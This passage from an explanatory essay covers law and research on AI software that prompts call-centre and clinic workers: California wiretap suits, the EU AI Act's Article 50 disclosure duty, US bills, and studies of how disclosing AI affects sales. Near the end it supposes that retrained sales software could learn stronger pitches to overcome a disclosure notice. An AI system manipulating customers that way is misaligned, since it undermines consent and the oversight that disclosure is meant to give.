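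One section of the California law bans recording calls that involve landline, cordless or mobile phones. In June 2026, in a case against the pizza chain Papa John's, a judge ruled that this section doesn't cover call centres whose workers take calls on internet-connected computers. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) presents the decision as a win for companies, but still advises them to play a clear recording notice before a worker joins the call. The decision doesn't settle cases like *Ambriz*, which are brought under a different section.

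Plaintiffs in federal court must also show concrete harm. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), an appeals court held that routine tracking of a website visitor wasn't enough when it collected nothing embarrassing or private. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) argues that the ruling threatens lawsuits based only on what a vendor could do with a call. But a phone call to a bank or a dentist can easily include private information, and the Illinois court accepted that secret listening was a sufficient injury in itself, though it dismissed the claim on other grounds.

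People are still filing cases. In October 2026, *Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) reported a proposed class action against Pega, whose software also guides SiriusXM's workers. Callers to U.S. Bank allege that Pega's voice AI transcribed and analysed their calls without consent. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes another case, in which a woman rang a Chipotle restaurant and reached an AI agent from SoundHound. She heard that the call "will be recorded", but argues that this didn't tell her that a separate AI company would receive her words and use them for its own purposes.

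#### What a win would give customers

If the plaintiffs win, companies might add a sentence such as "Google may listen to and analyse this call". They could also choose vendors whose contracts and systems prevent them from using the conversations for anything else. Either change would protect callers' privacy, but workers would still see the same prompts, and callers still wouldn't know about them.

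Conversely, a company could build its own coaching software, keep every transcript in-house and give a proper recording notice. It would then have little to fear from a claim that an outsider had listened in, however hard its software pushed customers to buy.

### The EU's disclosure rule

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act looks more relevant to influence. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It has applied since 2 August 2026. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

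A steered phone call falls outside this duty because the customer doesn't interact directly with the AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude cases in which a human stands between the AI and the other person, such as when customer service staff use AI tools to help them communicate. A worker who reads out an AI's sentence about a discount therefore doesn't have to mention the AI, although a chatbot giving the customer the same sentence would have to identify itself. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could disagree.

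It is less clear when text chats require disclosure. Under the guidelines, companies shouldn't avoid disclosure just because a human could step in or check the AI's replies. If a service mixes AI-written replies with human ones, the AI's replies require disclosure unless a human who is the customer's main contact has properly reviewed and sent them. If a worker handling several chats sends 40 AI drafts in ten minutes, each gets an average of 15 seconds, including time to read the customer's message. A regulator could reasonably doubt that this is a proper review, though the guidelines don't set a minimum time.

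The worker also deals with the AI, but the guidelines treat it as obvious to trained staff that an internal assistant is an AI. The rule can therefore apply to a phone call steered by AI without the worker or the customer learning anything new.

Article 50(3) also requires employers to tell people when a system infers their emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as the sound of their voice. The phone company whose software detected the shake in the widow's voice would have to tell her that it uses emotion recognition, but the AI Act doesn't require it to explain why. Data protection law requires companies to explain how they use personal data, though the explanation might be as bland as "to improve our service". Article 50(3) probably wouldn't apply if the software inferred her distress only from a transcript of her words.

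These rules are already in force, and the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2027 doesn't affect them. The only grace period under Article 50 was for marking AI-generated content, and it ended on 2 December 2026.

### Bills and laws in the United States

In July 2025 two American senators, Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice, introduced the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*. The bill would require a business that "uses artificial intelligence for customer service communication" to say so at the start of the call. The customer could then ask for an immediate transfer to a human in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the rules, which would take effect a year after the bill became law. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee.

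Read literally, the bill could cover a prompted worker, because it defines AI broadly enough to include software that makes recommendations and doesn't require the AI to speak to the customer. But a business would have to announce that it is using "a nonhuman, artificial intelligence or machine" for customer service, which sounds like a chatbot. Senator Ruben Gallego also said he wanted companies to say up front "if you're talking to an AI bot", according to his office's *Gallego, Justice Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans' Access*.

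The right to a transfer is poorly suited to steered calls. A customer already talking to a worker in Ohio could ask for a human and reach another worker in Ohio who uses the same software. The bill doesn't require the second worker to turn the software off.

Some state laws have a similar gap. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI to interact with consumers must say so if a consumer clearly asks. California requires clinics to label AI-generated messages about a patient's medical condition, but not if a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. This exemption makes sense if the professional really checks the message, but a patient who is concerned about who chose the software's objective still has a reason to want to know about the AI.

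### What happens when sellers disclose AI

Companies have a commercial reason not to tell customers they use AI. In a 2019 experiment on loan renewals, Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human. When the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases were more than 79.7% lower than when it did not disclose this.

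Customers who knew about the chatbot were curt and ended the call sooner. They also thought it was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though it was the same software. Their reaction shows that the information mattered to them, but not that it improved their decisions. Some may have turned down a loan they needed, and others one they would have regretted.

Disclosing the chatbot later in the call reduced the loss of sales. That is convenient for a company but bad for consent, because the customer has already listened to the pitch without knowing it came from a chatbot.

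The loss from disclosure might be smaller now. In 2026, Javo, the website sales chatbot, introduced itself as an AI and sold about as well as human staff. It also raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with having no sales agent on the site. But Tannenbaum didn't test a version that hid its identity, so the trial can't measure how much disclosure reduced sales. Javo's visitors had also opened the chat themselves, while Luo and colleagues' customers were answering a sales call.

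People can lose trust by disclosing that they used AI in their work. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found this in 13 experiments, reported in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), involving people such as teachers who used AI for grading. Explaining that a human had checked the work didn't remove the effect. People lost even more trust when someone else revealed their AI use than when they admitted it themselves.

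Neither team tested a human seller who admits that an AI is prompting them. The customers in Luo and colleagues' study learned that they were talking to a machine, and Schilke and Reimann's participants judged people who had used AI for their own work. Customers might react less strongly to a worker who admits to being prompted, because they still have a person to talk to, or more strongly, because an employer has set up the software to sell to them.

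The results suggest why few companies would voluntarily tell customers about their prompts. A company that did could lose sales to a competitor that said nothing. The greater damage from exposure gives companies a reason to be honest only if exposure is likely. Customers can't see the worker's screen, and in the echoborg experiments few people who met a human speaker suspected that a machine had supplied the words. Legally requiring every company to disclose its prompts would remove the competitive disadvantage.

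### What should a notice say?

A company could easily and truthfully start every call with "Our staff use AI", but that sentence covers both software that finds an order number and software that offers insurance to a grieving customer. The European Commission's guidelines reject a similarly vague statement, "Services on this website use AI", as a way to disclose a chatbot. If every company used such a sentence, customers would probably give it as little attention as they give the notice that the call is being recorded.

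A notice about the software's objective would be more useful. The worker could say, "Software is suggesting offers to me, and the company has set it to stop customers leaving." The customer would then know that the suggestions favor staying. An auditor could check the notice against the software's settings. However, a company with several ranked goals would have to choose which to mention.

But knowing about a bias doesn't let people correct for it fully. In the e-book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels only slightly weakened the chatbot's influence. Disclosure can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this than when they could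 hide it, and people didn't discount their advice enough to make up for it.

Software could respond in a similar way without anyone intending it. If a notice lowered sales and the vendor kept retraining the software on successful calls, it might learn stronger pitches that won back the lost customers. An employer that adds a notice should therefore check whether the prompts change afterwards.

A right to talk to a worker whom the software isn't prompting would let the customer refuse the software's influence and still get help. However, turning off all the software could make the service worse, since it may also look up answers and remind workers to make disclosures that protect the customer. It would make more sense to turn off only the prompts that recommend products or retention offers.

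Even then, the software would still have some influence on the conversation. A salesperson could keep using a closing line learned from earlier prompts, much as the support workers kept some of their new speed when their assistant broke down. The worker would also still have a sales target. And a company could discourage people from using the right by making them wait longer, so a regulator would need to compare waiting times.

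The worker could give the notice and offer the choice together: "Software may suggest offers to me while we talk, and it's set to raise sales. Would you like me to turn those suggestions off?" This would take about ten seconds. Asking is better than waiting for customers to opt out, since most don't know the suggestions exist. If a caller has just lost her husband, the company could turn the suggestions off without asking.

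In a clinic, the notice has to reach the doctor first, because a doctor can't tell a patient who paid for an alert unless the alert names the sponsor. A notice saying "An opioid manufacturer paid for this reminder" might also have made some doctors consider Practice Fusion's menu more carefully.
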